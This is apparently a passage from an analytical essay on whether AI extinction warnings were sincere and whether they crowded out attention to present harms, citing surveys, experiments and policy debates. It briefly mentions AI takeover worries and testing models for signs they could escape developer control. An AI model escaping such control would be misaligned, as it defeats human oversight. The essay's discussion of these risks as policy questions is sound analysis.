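| Timing | New names follow damage to reputation | New names follow technical progress | FTX collapsed and ChatGPT appeared in the same month, and the main renamings came the next year |

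The timing fits both explanations, so it can't help us choose between them. The other two rows favour a sincere change of belief. But some advocates had called the danger near before any of this happened. In 2021, on a podcast quoted in Current Affairs, Tallinn said that superintelligence would present "an existential risk in the next 10 or 50 years", and he contrasted it with runaway warming, which he placed many decades away at best. The same essay quotes Greaves and MacAskill's phrase "near-term risk of extinction", from their 2021 case for strong longtermism. They were comparing the coming century with millions of years, so their "near-term" was much looser than Alexander's, but the phrase was already in use at the height of longtermism's popularity.

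These statements make insincerity unlikely because they date from 2021, before the 2022 scandal. They also mean that shorter timelines can't be the whole reason for the new language. Many effective altruists most likely changed their message to fit what they had believed for years. Nanda and Alexander had openly recommended this in early 2022, and ChatGPT then made people much more willing to listen. Hinton and Bengio, by contrast, publicly changed their minds about when AGI would arrive.

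A stronger test would be whether advocates lose interest if the expected arrival of AGI moves back by decades. That can't be checked for 2020–2023, because the expected dates mostly moved closer.

Advocates have since chosen their message more deliberately. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a study by people at campaigning and policy groups, says that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. The study tested messages on 1,063 people and recommends talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. This is a more drastic change than replacing "long-term" with "near-term", because it substitutes a different danger. Campaigners who care about unemployment can follow the advice honestly, but those who raise unemployment only to win support for measures against extinction would be doing what Barnes called "somewhat deceptive".

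AI companies have a more obvious motive to exaggerate. In May 2026 Bender told the BBC that their warnings were "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). She thought the companies were trying to distract people from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. De (2026), in a study of how companies talk about safety, likewise describes this talk as a "strategic discourse" shaped by those with the resources to influence regulation. An executive who says that a product could end the world also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, and investors may notice only the claim about power.

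A motive does not prove that the executives are lying. What they said before they had anything to sell would be better evidence than what they say now. But their warnings should count for less than Hinton's, since he left Google partly so he could speak freely.

### Did warnings of extinction crowd out present harms?

The diversion claim doesn't depend on anyone's motives. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides it into two steps: talk of existential risk causes something, such as more investment in AI or a larger public role for technology executives, and this then distracts people from present harms. The first step is doubtful for investment, because ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the boom and could also have caused the fear. The second step is more plausible for executives, who may oppose regulation while offering to regulate themselves. The paper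 also questions whether any distraction is deliberate. It notes that companies publicly show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands, and that agreements at OpenAI seemed designed to restrict discussion of all kinds of harm.

The most direct evidence is about the public and comes from three online experiments in 2024, reported in Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 each from the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT rewrote the headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would not differ between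 groups.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the effect of reading about existential risk.

| What people rated | Scale | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (Study 1) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
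| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

If the headlines distracted people, the last three rows should be negative, but the only negative number is the fall of 0.42. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would look significant by luck even if the headlines did nothing. After they corrected for the number of tests, the fall just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). It also did not reappear in Study 3, where the p-value implies that the true effect was between about −0.2 and +0.4. The only clear effects after the correction were the two in the first row and the rise of 0.18, which is the opposite of distraction. Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they read.

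This is strong evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. However, participants could give both dangers a nine in the ratings in the table, while a parliamentary committee with time for one inquiry has to choose between them. Participants also answered in a single sitting, so their ratings may not show what years of such coverage would do. In a real newspaper, a story about extinction may take the place of a story about wrongful arrests, which readers then never see.

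In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said cautiously that the discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" happening at the expense of alertness to present problems. Some advocates claimed more. A blogger wrote in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that she had checked the common claim about distraction and that it "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review published in September 2026, is closer to Hoes's position. It treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around harms researchers have already documented.

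Politicians heard both the warnings and the critics. In 2023 the president of the European Commission repeated the Center for AI Safety's phrase about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, add that in October 2024 Bengio became chair of a working group for the Commission's code of practice on AI. Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. But a House of Lords committee concluded that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee counted cyber attacks, disinformation and child sexual exploitation material among these problems, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

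These examples show that the extinction warning reached people with power. To show that it diverted them from present harms, a researcher would have to find something that governments failed to do about those harms because of the warning. One way would be to count the bills, hearings and enforcement actions on discrimination or surveillance before and after the spring of 2023, and compare countries where such warnings were prominent with countries where they were not. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Critics may reasonably answer that lost opportunities are hard to document, but that difficulty isn't evidence that the diversion happened.

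Bristow and colleagues found that the two sides disagreed about whether funding was imbalanced at all. The answer probably depends on where the money comes from. If a funder like Open Philanthropy had never taken up AI safety, it would more likely have spent the money on effective altruism's other causes, such as pandemics, malaria or farm animals, than on algorithmic bias. But research on extinction and research on discrimination may compete directly for a government research council's money, or for the only open post in a university department.

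Publications offer a little evidence about researchers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh) collected 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018 and half from AI safety, and used a language model to score how much each paper engaged with the other field. The model classed 95.4% as disengaged. Of the other 163 papers, 72 acknowledged the other field while pursuing a separate agenda, 59 tried to build on both, and only 32 were openly hostile. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* used a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers and also found that researchers were connected mostly to others in their own field, with few and fragile links between the two.

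Research on present harms and research on catastrophic risk seem to have grown side by side, rather than one displacing the other. Nearly 1,800 papers at two conferences is a substantial literature on present harms. But the figures can't show how many more there would have been without the warnings about catastrophic risk, or whether anyone in government read the papers.

Another objection is that neither side's list of urgent harms represents most of the world. The paper on the Global Digital Compact, a United Nations agreement, points out that misinformation was doing political damage in Kenya before large language models existed. It argues that rich countries' fear of extinction encourages more investment in the digital economy while poorer countries bear the costs. The paper doesn't dismiss existential risk entirely, but asks whose livelihood is at stake when governments treat it as the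 most important risk.

### What both sides would regulate

The two sides agree on more policies than their arguments suggest. The "Stochastic Parrots" reply to the pause letter was hostile, but it supported some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks that help people tell real media from synthetic media. The reply, which DAIR published, also called for companies to document their training data and model designs, and for the builders of AI systems to be accountable for what those systems produce. The pause letter asked for safety rules "rigorously audited" by outside experts, Popular Science reported. People worried about an AI takeover and people worried about discrimination both need to know what a company has built, and both want the company held responsible if it causes harm.

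According to Bristow and colleagues, both sides also think that technology companies rarely take ethics seriously, that competition between the companies makes this worse, and that mistakes built into AI now will be hard to undo. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found a similar overlap in research. Researchers in both fields worry about transparency, results that nobody can reproduce, and weak governance.

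Some researchers had argued before ChatGPT that AI's present harms and the risk of extinction are connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes how existing systems, besides already harming society, could make a catastrophe more likely without AGI by aggravating other existential risks. Crary makes a comparable point about the environment. Ord thought environmental damage was more likely to lead to extinction indirectly, through political instability, than directly, and Crary saw no reason why this should make it less urgent. The argument gives people who fear extinction a reason to care about present harms, but it has a drawback for the critics because it bases the value of preventing those harms partly on reducing the risk of extinction.

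Safety researchers have also disputed that anyone must choose between discussing present harms and discussing extinction. In August 2023, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023), published in Time magazine, defended the extinction warning and said that people should talk about present harms too. A later call to prohibit superintelligence listed economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties alongside possible extinction. It would keep the ban until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in" (quoted by thezvi in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*). The "Stochastic Parrots" authors had also wanted the public to have a say, and named groups including immigrants under digital surveillance, gig workers, artists, and the workers who filter the output of AI systems.

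Even if people agreed on audits and liability, they would still have to decide how to use them. An inspector with a limited budget would have to choose between testing a hiring program for discrimination and testing a new model for signs that it could escape its developers' control.
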